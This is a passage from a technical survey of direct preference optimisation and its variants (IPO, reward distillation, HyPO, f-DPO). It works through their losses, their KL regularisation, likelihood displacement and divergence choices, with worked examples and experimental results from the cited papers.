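$$\Big(m-\frac{1}{\beta}\Big)^2 + m^2 = 2\Big(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

IPO trains the margin on every pair towards 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1. If the margin exceeds this target, the gradient changes sign and brings it back down. The gradient of the DPO loss on a single label always pushes the margin up.

If a fraction $p$ of many labels favour $y_1$, the best IPO margin is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. The table compares it with DPO's:

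| Labellers preferring $y_1$ | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 | 12 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 | 19.6 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 | 20 |

At the same β, IPO is more conservative than DPO, even when labellers are almost evenly split. If IPO's β is a quarter of DPO's, the two methods' margins nearly match for preferences up to 80% and differ greatly only when labellers are close to unanimous. Comparing the methods at the same β therefore mostly tests the strength of the penalty.

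When each pair has one label, IPO sets the same 5-nat target whether 51% of annotators would prefer the chosen response or all of them would. This target limits the damage from a wrong label but doesn't help identify it.

### Tests with three and four responses

Azar and colleagues tested both losses on bandit problems, which have no prompt and only a few possible responses. They gave the policy one parameter per response and trained it for 18,000 steps.

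In the first test, response A beat B and C, and B beat C, once each. DPO ended with all its probability on A at every β tested. IPO stayed near the reference when β was large. With a uniform reference, the IPO optimum for these three comparisons gives A a probability of 0.45 at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 0.1.

The second test concerned a response that never wins. DPO reportedly reduced its probability to zero at every β, and IPO did not. The printed dataset can't produce this result, because it contains only two comparisons, both between the other two responses and with opposite outcomes. Training on those data with either loss would leave a uniform policy unchanged, so the dataset is probably misprinted. The claim still follows from the theory for any response that has lost its only comparison, and such responses are common in real data.

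A third test used four responses with partly circular preferences. At β = 0.1, DPO chose a response that beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. IPO chose the response that beats each of its three rivals 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the heavy weight that log-odds give the 99% win. But if every pair is equally common, the DPO loss is lowest when each response's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins, which also ranks IPO's choice first. Something else in the experiment, perhaps the particular sample of comparisons, must explain DPO's choice.

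### Minimisers that abandon the preferred response

The margin can be infinite even when the preferred response has a low probability. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) worked out which policies minimise the DPO loss when no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. The loss approaches its minimum whenever the probability of every rejected response goes to zero and every preferred response keeps some probability above zero, however small. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to responses outside the dataset.

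The earlier pair had reference log-probabilities of −42 and −44. If training moved the policy's log-probabilities to −500 and −1,000, the margin would be 498 and the loss at β = 0.1 would be about $2\times10^{-22}$. That is close to the minimum of zero, yet the preferred response would have lost 458 nats and the model would almost never produce it.

To show how training could get there, Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words model, which gives each word one score and ignores word order. If the vocabulary has 1,000 initially equally likely words and "the film was good" is preferred to "the film was bad", the shared words cancel in the DPO loss, so training raises the score of "good", lowers that of "bad" and leaves the other scores unchanged. The log-probability of the preferred sentence first rises from −27.6 to about −23, then falls as "good" takes probability from "the", "film" and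 "was". By the time the score of "good" has risen by 20, the sentence's log-probability is −60, and nearly all the probability is on "good good good good".

The example is exaggerated, because a real language model can make "good" more likely in one position without making it more likely everywhere. But it resembles the repeated "when" that Rafailov and colleagues got from their unweighted baseline. Fisch and colleagues also find that the preferred response degrades fastest when the two responses are similar, as they are here.

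Their remedy, reward distillation, puts a reward model back. One first trains it on the preference pairs, then trains the policy to reproduce its reward gaps with the loss

$$\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta m\big)^2.$$

Reward models output finite numbers, so the target margin is also finite. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 2 between the two responses gives a target margin of 20 nats. The policy generates no text during training, and all the rewards can be computed beforehand. IPO is equivalent to the case where every pair has the same reward gap.

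Fisch and colleagues also add a forward KL penalty, which they derive from maximising the worst-case improvement across a set of plausible reward models. Their most elaborate method combines the penalty with five reward models.

In the main test, a reward model relabelled pairs of Reddit post summaries and later scored the trained policies, so the true reward was known. Each method trained a small PaLM 2 model on 30,000 of these pairs, and the longer summary won in 20% to 80% of them, depending on the training set. When it won in 50% or fewer, all three methods with distillation beat both DPO and IPO. DPO with the forward KL added but no distillation did not outperform the distilled methods.

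This is stronger evidence that distillation helps than that infinite targets cause the problem. IPO and the forward KL penalty both remove the infinite target, yet neither matched distillation where the data favoured short summaries. Distillation's advantage may come from what the reward models learned about summary quality rather than from finite margins. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, without an added length bias, distillation from one reward model tied with DPO, with each winning 48.2% of comparisons. Distillation from five reward models beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%.

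### What stops the margin before infinity

The bandit tests show how the policy changes as the loss approaches its minimum, but ordinary DPO runs stop long before that point. The first bandit test used each comparison about 54,000 times, while Liu and colleagues trained their chat models on each pair three times.

How far a run gets depends on β. Suppose plain gradient descent adjusts the margin on one pair directly, and write $T$ for the number of steps times the step size. The scaled margin $s = \beta m$ then satisfies $e^s + s - 1 = \beta^2 T$, which gives these margins in nats:

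| $T$ | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 46 | 44 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 92 | 457 |

Every column grows forever, but at β = 1 a hundredfold increase in training adds less than 5 nats. As Fisch and colleagues put it, β can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but can't change the destination. This explains how β can have no effect on the optimum for a one-label pair and still have a large effect in every sweep. (Adam weakens the brake, because it enlarges gradients that have become small.)

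Stopping early therefore works as a regulariser, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge. But it is imprecise, because training stops on all pairs at the same time. In the bag-of-words analysis, stopping early enough to protect pairs of similar responses leaves the more distinct pairs undertrained. The training loss also doesn't indicate when to stop, since it keeps falling as the margins grow.

Beta can still limit the policy when each pair is labelled only once, because pairs are not independent: the labels on similar pairs can disagree. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs in which one response is more concise, and the concise one wins 800 of them. A model that could distinguish the responses only by their concision would have to use the same margin for all 1,000 pairs. With β = 0.1, the 200 losses would keep that margin at 13.9 nats, just as if 1,000 people had labelled one pair and split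 800 to 200.

A large model isn't limited in this way, because it has far more parameters than there are pairs and could memorise each label. Whether it does depends on how long it trains. The DPO runs that left most of the reference's wrong rankings uncorrected were far from infinite margins. The always-wins argument therefore correctly describes the minimum of the loss but poorly predicts the result of a short run.

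### What IPO leaves unbounded

A finite margin bounds the ratio of the two responses' probabilities but does not bound either probability on its own, because any factor common to both cancels. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) raise this objection to both losses in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, and conclude that the KL regularisation fails in IPO as well as in DPO. They add a separate term that keeps the policy close to the reference policy's training data.

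Azar and colleagues give an example of this in an appendix. The reference is uniform over three responses, but the data compare only two of them. If the first always wins and β = 0.1, any policy that makes the first $e^5$ (about 148) times as probable as the second minimises the IPO loss. Those two responses could together have 99% of the probability or a millionth of it, with the rest on the third. Their proof that IPO has a unique optimum assumes that the sampling distribution covers every response the reference could give, but no dataset of text covers them all.

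IPO's bound on the margin also depends on which pairs were compared. If A beat B, B beat C, and nobody compared A with C, the 5-nat target for each compared pair at β = 0.1 puts A 10 nats ahead of C. If A also beats C in a direct comparison, the lead falls to 6.7 nats, because the 5-nat target now applies to that pair too. Fisch and colleagues point out that this is backwards, since the extra win should increase confidence in A.

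IPO has not clearly replaced DPO in practice. Azar and colleagues trained no language models, and in the summarisation test distillation beat both IPO and DPO at low length shares. Rafailov and colleagues included IPO as one of the two related losses in their experiments on overoptimization. Win rates still rose and then fell as the KL grew, so a finite target for each pair evidently doesn't prevent overoptimization.

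### How sampling and the reference enter IPO's solution

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study IPO's optimum for one prompt with a fixed list of responses, assuming that the true preferences are known:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{v(y)/\beta}.$$

The original notation uses β for the inverse of the KL coefficient. As in DPO, the reference probabilities are multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. The sampling distribution μ affects $v$, because a win rate depends on the opponents. When the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on which pairs were sampled, but IPO's does.

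Suppose response A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B always beats C. A is the only response that beats every other, yet with a uniform reference, IPO gives B a higher probability than A unless C makes up less than 2% of the sampled responses. B's wins against C raise its average win rate. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution avoids this for all preferences, though for any given set of preferences, some distribution ranks the overall winner first. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, IPO ranks the responses correctly whatever the sampling distribution.

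They also analyse repeated training, in which each round's policy supplies some of the next round's samples and part of its reference. IPO's bound applies to one round only. With two responses, one of which always wins, each round at β = 0.1 adds 5 nats. If the reference is reset to the current policy every time, ten rounds add 50 nats. Chen and colleagues prove that under a full reset the policy ends up giving only the top response, provided that one can rank the responses so that each does at least as well as the next against every response, and strictly better against at least one. (A, B and C above don't meet this condition, because B does better than A against C.)

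Circular preferences can prevent the policy from settling. Suppose response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 80% of the time. With a fixed uniform reference and all samples drawn from the current policy, an even split among the three responses becomes unstable when β is below about 0.17, and the policy cycles around it.

In simulations on small preference tables built from human ratings, Chen and colleagues found that giving the current policy more weight in the reference and lowering β both led to stronger cycling or less varied policies. They report the same kinds of instability for DPO. However, they trained no language models, and they made the tables by choosing a rating criterion at random for each pair, which itself tends to create cycles. Their count of 118 circular tables, against 4,924 that met the ranking condition, is therefore weak evidence of how often people's preferences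 are circular.

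## Does DPO keep the model close to the reference on responses outside its data?

DPO does not reliably keep the model close to the reference on responses outside its data. As Jiang and colleagues objected, multiplying the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor leaves the DPO loss unchanged. If that factor is below one, the lost probability must go to other responses, and the loss does not determine which ones.

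### A small error that moves most of the probability

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, construct an example with three responses. Suppose the reference gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero. The ideal policy then gives the third response zero as well. Now suppose training leaves the implicit rewards of the first two responses 0.05 too low. An implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, so both log-probabilities end up 0.05/β below their ideal values, and the third response takes what they lose:

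| β | Kept by the first two | Moved to the third | KL if the third has a reference log-probability of −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 4.7 nats |
| 0.1 | 61% | 39% | 38.7 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 99.3 nats |

In every row, the DPO loss equals the ideal policy's loss because the two errors are equal and cancel. A smaller β makes the outcome worse because the same error in reward corresponds to a larger error in log-probability.

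Song and colleagues conclude that the KL can be infinite. That requires the reference to give some response a probability of exactly zero. Language models don't do this, because the function that turns their scores into probabilities always returns a positive number, so in practice the KL is large but finite. The last column of the table shows the KL when the third response is a string that the reference almost never produces and the first two have equal rewards.

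The example uses Song and colleagues' assumption that the implicit rewards have a small mean squared error on responses drawn from the reference (0.0025 here). This assumption favors DPO, because the DPO loss fits only differences in reward and so doesn't guarantee a small error. Without the assumption, the first two responses could lose almost all of their probability at any β.

A related construction in their appendix needs no zeros. Suppose every response has a true reward of 0, and the implicit reward is right everywhere except on one response, where it is 10 too high. If the reference gives that response a probability of 1 in 10,000, the mean squared error is only 0.01. But at β = 0.1, the policy multiplies the response's odds by $e^{100}$ and produces almost nothing else. The reverse KL is 9.2 nats, and the forward KL is about 91 because the policy gives almost no probability to nearly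 everything the reference would produce.

### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues turn the example into a general condition on coverage. They assume that the responses in the dataset come from the reference. Global coverage then means that a single constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ satisfies

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad\text{for every policy } \pi.$$

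If no such constant exists, a policy can have accurate implicit rewards on the reference's responses and still score minus infinity on the original objective. If one exists, the DPO policy's score is below the ideal policy's by at most a multiple of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit rewards.

The condition must hold for every policy, including one that always gives the reference's least probable response, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ has to be at least 1 divided by that response's probability. A language model with a limit on response length therefore technically meets the condition. But if its least probable response has a log-probability of −100, the constant is about $10^{43}$, and no achievable error is small enough to make the guarantee useful.

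Online training needs less. Suppose the learned reward always lies between −R′ and R′, which developers can ensure by clipping it. Under the ideal policy, the log-ratio of a response is $r/\beta - \log Z(x)$. The first term is at most R′/β and $\log Z(x)$ is at least −R′/β, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The reference then only has to cover policies within that distance of it, a condition Song and colleagues call local coverage. The guarantee has the same form as before, with a constant that is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$ and may be much smaller. DPO doesn't get this guarantee because its reward is β times a log-ratio that has no bound on responses outside the data.

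The bound is loose at the values of β that people use. With R′ = 5 and β = 0.1, it allows 100 nats, about as much as the worst row of the table. It also applies to the exact optimum, which PPO only approximates. Limiting KL also permits extreme changes to individual responses. Under a limit of 10 nats, a policy can give 10% of its probability to a response that is $e^{100}$ times less probable under the reference than under the policy. This is one motivation for chi-squared regularisation.

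### Policies that DPO allows and PPO doesn't

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) had made a similar argument shortly before, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. They prove that every policy PPO can find by optimising a reward fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss, but that the reverse is false. Their example uses the same reference as above and a single pair, in which the first response beats the second. A policy that gives the first response 10% probability and the third 90% minimises the DPO loss, because it gives the second response zero probability. PPO can't produce this policy, because the reference gives the third response zero probability.

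The theorem depends heavily on that zero probability. If the reference and a DPO policy both give every response a nonzero probability, the policy is the ideal policy for its own implicit reward, and that reward fits the preference data exactly as well as the policy does. If nothing restricted the learned reward, RLHF could learn the same one and PPO could end at the same policy. For real language models, the difference between DPO and PPO must come from limits on the reward and from how well a reward model generalises to responses that nobody compared.

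Xu and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with eight prompts and eight possible responses, using small neural networks. The preference data covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated some uncovered responses too, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the best response to each prompt. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which PPO applies to whatever the policy generates.

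"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment? A Comprehensive Study" reports that PPO also beat DPO in all its experiments with language models, from dialogue to programming contests. This is weaker evidence about the KL penalty, because PPO also had a separate reward model, new samples generated during training, and careful tuning. Slowly updating the reference toward the policy was important to PPO's results in these experiments, so the best PPO runs didn't hold the policy close to the original SFT model either.

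### A squared penalty on the dataset's pairs

The DPO loss does contain a form of regularisation. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, find it by approximating the loss near a margin of zero. For a pair with margin $m$,

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta m}{2} + \frac{\beta^2 m^2}{8}.$$

The second term favours a larger margin, and the third penalises its square. For the earlier pair, with a margin of 3 at β = 0.1, the approximation and the exact loss both give 0.554. The approximation reaches its minimum at a margin of 2/β, or 20 nats at β = 0.1. It is no longer accurate there, and the exact loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

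The KL penalty turns out to be a squared penalty as well. Writing $h_\theta$ for the log-ratio, Tang and colleagues show that

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac{1}{2}h_\theta(x,y)^2\Big].$$

A step that reduces the KL therefore shrinks the squared log-ratios of responses that the policy generates, whereas the regularisation in the DPO loss shrinks squared margins on the pairs in the dataset. In the three-response example with equal rewards, the margin between the first two responses is zero at every β, so the squared penalty is also zero, but the KL reaches 99 nats. A few samples from the policy would be enough to detect the problem, because 39% of its responses at β = 0.1 would be the third response.

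The squared penalty is lowest whenever the policy's probabilities for the responses in the data equal the reference's multiplied by a common factor. Tang and colleagues state that it is lowest when the two match, which is the case where the factor is one. If the factor is below one, the policy has moved probability to responses outside the data, and the penalty is still at its lowest.

Tang and colleagues also tracked the squared penalty and the KL while training models to summarise Reddit posts. When β was large, the squared penalty stayed low and the KL rose and fell with it. When β was small, the squared penalty grew quickly and predicted the KL poorly. Even in the range where the two were closely related, the KL went from about 0.3 to 32 nats while the squared penalty went from about 0.03 to 3. Tang and colleagues describe the variation in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic. Both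 grew about a hundredfold, but the KL was about ten times as large, so a small absolute change in the penalty could accompany a large change in the KL.

The same pattern appeared in a comparison of six losses, including those of DPO and IPO. The choice of loss made little difference to the KL at small β, but at large β the squared loss kept the KL lower than DPO's loss did. DPO at β = 0.01 easily reached a high KL and lost quality, whereas at β = 100 it stayed so close to the reference that it couldn't reach its best performance. So β does limit the distance from the reference in practice, but it does this best when the policy has hardly moved and a limit is least necessary.

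### Adding the KL penalty back

Since the KL has to be measured on the policy's own responses, Song and colleagues propose generating some. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term uses the preference pairs as usual. For the second, the policy generates responses to prompts from the dataset, and the policy and the reference each compute the probability of those responses. HyPO needs neither labels for these responses nor a reward model.

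They compared HyPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with β = 0.05 for both methods and three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the summaries:

| Model | Method | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

The reduction in KL is many times the spread between seeds. The gain in win rate is about two standard errors for the smaller model and clearer for the larger one. Over five passes through the data, KL also grew less with HyPO than with DPO.

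DPO and HyPO both still end far from the reference. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so DPO's 69 nats is at least 1.3 nats per token. At 1.3 nats, a typical token in the DPO model's output is about 3.7 times as probable under that model as under the reference. HyPO's 49 nats is at least 0.9 nats per token. Ziegler and colleagues held their sentiment model to about 0.4 nats per token.

The penalty works with a weight λ of only 0.0001. One likely reason is that the DPO loss doesn't change when the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fall by the same factor, so it doesn't counteract even a weak penalty on such a fall.

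On general chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 26.0 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 before training, 28.4 after DPO and 30.7 after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. But HyPO also penalised long responses in this experiment, so the KL term may not account for all of the difference. HyPO is also slower because it generates text during training. One pass over the data took 18 hours, compared with 3 for DPO.

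HyPO's win rates remained below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward function may generalise better than DPO's implicit one, a difference their theory doesn't capture. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) supports this with controlled experiments on why iterative versions of DPO generally outperform the offline one. A key factor was the explicit preference model that the iterative procedure adds. Zhang then trains such a model offline and has the policy learn from its probabilities instead of from hard labels, much as Fisch and colleagues did with rewards. If this explanation is right, part of the advantage usually credited to online training comes from better labels and doesn't require sampling from the policy.

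### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Both probabilities have fallen together in experiments. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, plotted the two log-ratios during DPO training at four values of β from 0.02 to 0.2. The margin grew in every run, as intended, but both log-ratios became negative. They fell less when β was larger. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both responses also drop sharply on test data, so the fall isn't limited to the training pairs.

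Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss also falls. It is benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

A long response has a tiny probability to begin with, so a drop in that probability frees almost none for other responses. The drop matters because it may mean that many similar responses are also becoming less likely.

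Razin and colleagues started with one-token responses because the preferred response can then hold most of the probability. They trained models to state whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When DPO trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When it trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that gained included "No" and "Never". Training models to prefer "Yes" to "No" also caused large falls in the probability of "Yes", but that probability went to other spellings of "yes". IPO gave similar results.

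The cause is how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the prompt into a vector, called a hidden embedding, and computes each token's logit as the inner product of that embedding and the token's own vector. To raise the preferred token relative to the rejected one, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. The logit of every other token whose vector points in that direction also rises.

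Suppose the token vectors have two coordinates, and the first measures how negative the word is. With the vectors below, the direction from "Never" to "No" is (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1). One step in that direction gives:

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
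| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The margin has grown by 2 nats, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the main difference between "No" and "Never" is that "No" is less negative, and "Yes" is less negative still.

For longer responses, displacement also depends on the hidden embeddings at each position. Write $S_w$ and $S_l$ for the sums of the hidden embeddings along the preferred and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues derive a score for how much displacement a pair should cause, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

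$$\mathrm{CHES} = S_w\cdot S_l - \|S_w\|^2.$$

A high CHES score means that the model represents the two responses in a pair similarly. To test whether the score predicts a drop in the preferred response's probability, the researchers ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by CHES score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Edit distance, which measures how much the two texts differ, did not predict this drop.

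### Safety training that reduced refusals

The most worrying result comes from training models to refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, both already instruction-tuned, generate two responses to each unsafe prompt. They always preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts.

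An effective KL penalty would not necessarily have prevented this. A policy's refusal rate can fall from 74.4% to 33.4% with a KL divergence from the reference of as little as 0.37 nats, because the original Llama model already complied with about a quarter of the requests. The probability moved to harmful responses that the reference gave fairly often, whereas in Song and colleagues' example it moved to a response that the reference never gives.

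DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes a fall in the preferred response costly. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred response is less probable than under the reference:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[m - \lambda\max(0,\,-h_\theta(x,y_w))\big]\Big).$$

Suppose both log-probabilities fall, the preferred one by 10 nats and the rejected one by 15. The DPO margin is then 5. With λ = 5, DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty of 50, which makes the margin −45, so the pair gets a large weight until the preferred response recovers. Xie and colleagues liken this to adding a supervised loss that depends on how far the preferred response has fallen. The penalty applies only to the preferred responses. Keeping one long response at its original probability leaves nearly all of the probability free to move, unless the effect carries over to similar responses.

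Razin and colleagues instead changed the data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO on this subset raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised loss on the full dataset also prevented the drop, but improved refusals less. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores, so the filter mostly selected examples that showed the intended distinction. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

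These experiments use models of at most 8 billion parameters and data in which most pairs are near-ties. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign in that setting.

### Falling probabilities as correct extrapolation

Song and colleagues go further and argue that the preferred response should sometimes become less likely. If neither response in a pair is very good, a model that has learned why one is better should shift probability toward responses that are better than both.

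They give an example with three responses, each described by two features: (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the reference gives each response a probability of one third. The data compare only the first two responses. With weights of 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, so labellers almost always prefer the second response to the first. (The printed weights are 10 and 1, but the example needs the third response to be the best, and those weights would make it the worst.) A policy that scores responses by the same features learns the weights from these comparisons and applies them to the third response. At β = 1, the ideal policy gives the third response 98.9% and the second only 1.1%. The second response is therefore 30 times less likely than under the reference, even though labellers preferred it, and this is correct because the third response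 has a much higher reward.

Song and colleagues simulated DPO and online reinforcement learning with 100 responses and 16 features. The data covered only 50 of the responses and left out the best one. Both methods lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best one. A second simulation had no features, so nothing learned about one response applied to any other. With 500 responses and data on half of them, DPO still raised the average probability of the other half, but it had no information about which of those responses were good.

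Both this argument and Razin and colleagues' results describe a policy that continues in the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. That direction leads to a better response in Song and colleagues' example, but when "Never" is rejected and "No" is preferred, it leads to "Yes". The result is good if the difference the model represents between the two responses is the one labellers cared about. In the refusal experiment it usually wasn't, because both responses were refusals and neither needed replacing with something outside the pair.

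A fall in the preferred response's probability therefore doesn't reliably show that DPO has gone wrong, and preventing it has a drawback. In the two-feature example, DPO-Positive would penalise the policy for moving probability from the second response to the best one.

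## Would a different divergence from the reference work better than KL?

A different divergence can work better when training runs long or β is small. In one set of tests, a penalty that combines KL with the chi-squared divergence kept a summarisation model usable at settings where DPO's win rate fell below 1%. At a standard DPO setting, the two methods did about equally well. The evidence for the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences is weaker.

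### How another divergence changes the loss

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derive a DPO-style loss for a whole family of penalties. Write $u = \pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the probability ratio of a response, so that $\log u$ is its log-ratio. An f-divergence averages a convex function $f$ of this ratio over the reference's responses:

$$D_f(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[f(u)\big], \qquad f(1) = 0.$$

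Choosing $f(u) = u\log u$ gives the reverse KL, and $f(u) = -\log u$ gives the forward KL. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which sums the KL divergences of the two policies from their average, is also an $f$-divergence.

Suppose $D_f$ replaces the KL in the original objective. Giving a response slightly more probability gains its reward $r$ and costs $\beta f'(u)$, where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so $r - \beta f'(u)$ must be the same for every response to the prompt. Reward differences therefore equal differences in $\beta f'(u)$, and the loss on a pair is

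$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(u_w) - \beta f'(u_l)\big).$$

For the reverse KL, $f'(u) = \log u + 1$. The constant terms cancel, which leaves the DPO loss. Wang and colleagues call the general method f-DPO.

The argument works only if the optimal policy gives every response some probability, because one can't take probability from a response that has none. Wang and colleagues therefore require $f'$ to be undefined at $u = 0$. For the divergences they use, $f'$ falls to minus infinity as $u$ approaches zero, so the optimal policy never drops a response completely. The chi-squared divergence doesn't meet this condition.

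DPO's loss stays the same when both responses in a pair become less likely by the same factor. The other divergences remove this indifference, but in an unhelpful direction. The table uses the earlier pair, which had log-ratios of 2 and −1, and then lowers both log-probabilities by 10 nats, with β = 0.1 throughout:

| Divergence | $f'(u)$ | Loss at 2 and −1 | Loss at −8 and −11 |
|---|---|---|---|
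| Reverse KL | $\log u + 1$ | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Forward KL | $-1/u$ | 0.57 | about 0 |

Of the divergences, forward KL most heavily penalises a policy for making the reference's responses very unlikely. Yet the loss derived from it falls almost to zero when both responses in a pair become very unlikely, because the rejected response then has an implicit reward of about −6,000. As with DPO, the loss is calculated only on the pairs and doesn't measure the divergence it was derived from.

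### Accuracy and variety

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's comparisons with six divergences. Three of these were α-divergences, which lie between the reverse KL (α = 0) and the forward KL (α = 1). They then sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of those responses overlaps, so a lower value means more variety. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

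| Divergence | Accuracy on preference pairs | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Variety increases down the table while accuracy mostly falls. Wang and colleagues present this as a trade-off that developers can adjust to suit an application.

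The accuracy figures are all multiples of 1/256, so the test set probably had 256 pairs. In that case, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon differ by one pair. Forward KL's 54.3% is also within sampling error of the 50% that guessing would give, so its outputs may be more varied mostly because the model learned little from the preferences.

The form of the loss may explain why the model trained with forward KL learned little. At β = 0.1, if the preferred response stays at its reference probability and the rejected one falls by 4 nats, the forward KL loss gives the pair a weight of only 0.005. Ordinary DPO needs a margin of about 54 nats to reach the same weight. Forward KL therefore stops training on a pair after a small change, as a large β does in DPO. Showing that the divergence itself improves the trade-off would require comparing it with DPO at several values of β, but the table has only one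 run per divergence.

The strength of the penalty at a given β depends on the divergence. For small changes from the reference policy, the Jensen–Shannon penalty is half as large as the KL penalty at the same β.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes DPO's loss of diversity to the reverse KL, which favours a few high-reward responses. But changing the divergence can't correct a lopsided reference, one of the two causes of collapse that GX-Chen and colleagues identified. Under any divergence that f-DPO allows, two responses with equal rewards have equal values of $f'(u)$, and so equal ratios $u$ of policy to reference probability. The ideal policy therefore keeps the reference's odds between them.

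Wang and colleagues also measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration error grew during training under all the divergences, but it grew less with a larger β. They also prove that a small divergence between two policies limits the difference in their calibration errors, so a policy that stays near a well-calibrated reference also stays fairly well calibrated.

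### A penalty that caps how far a response can rise

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in its reward. They add the chi-squared divergence to it:

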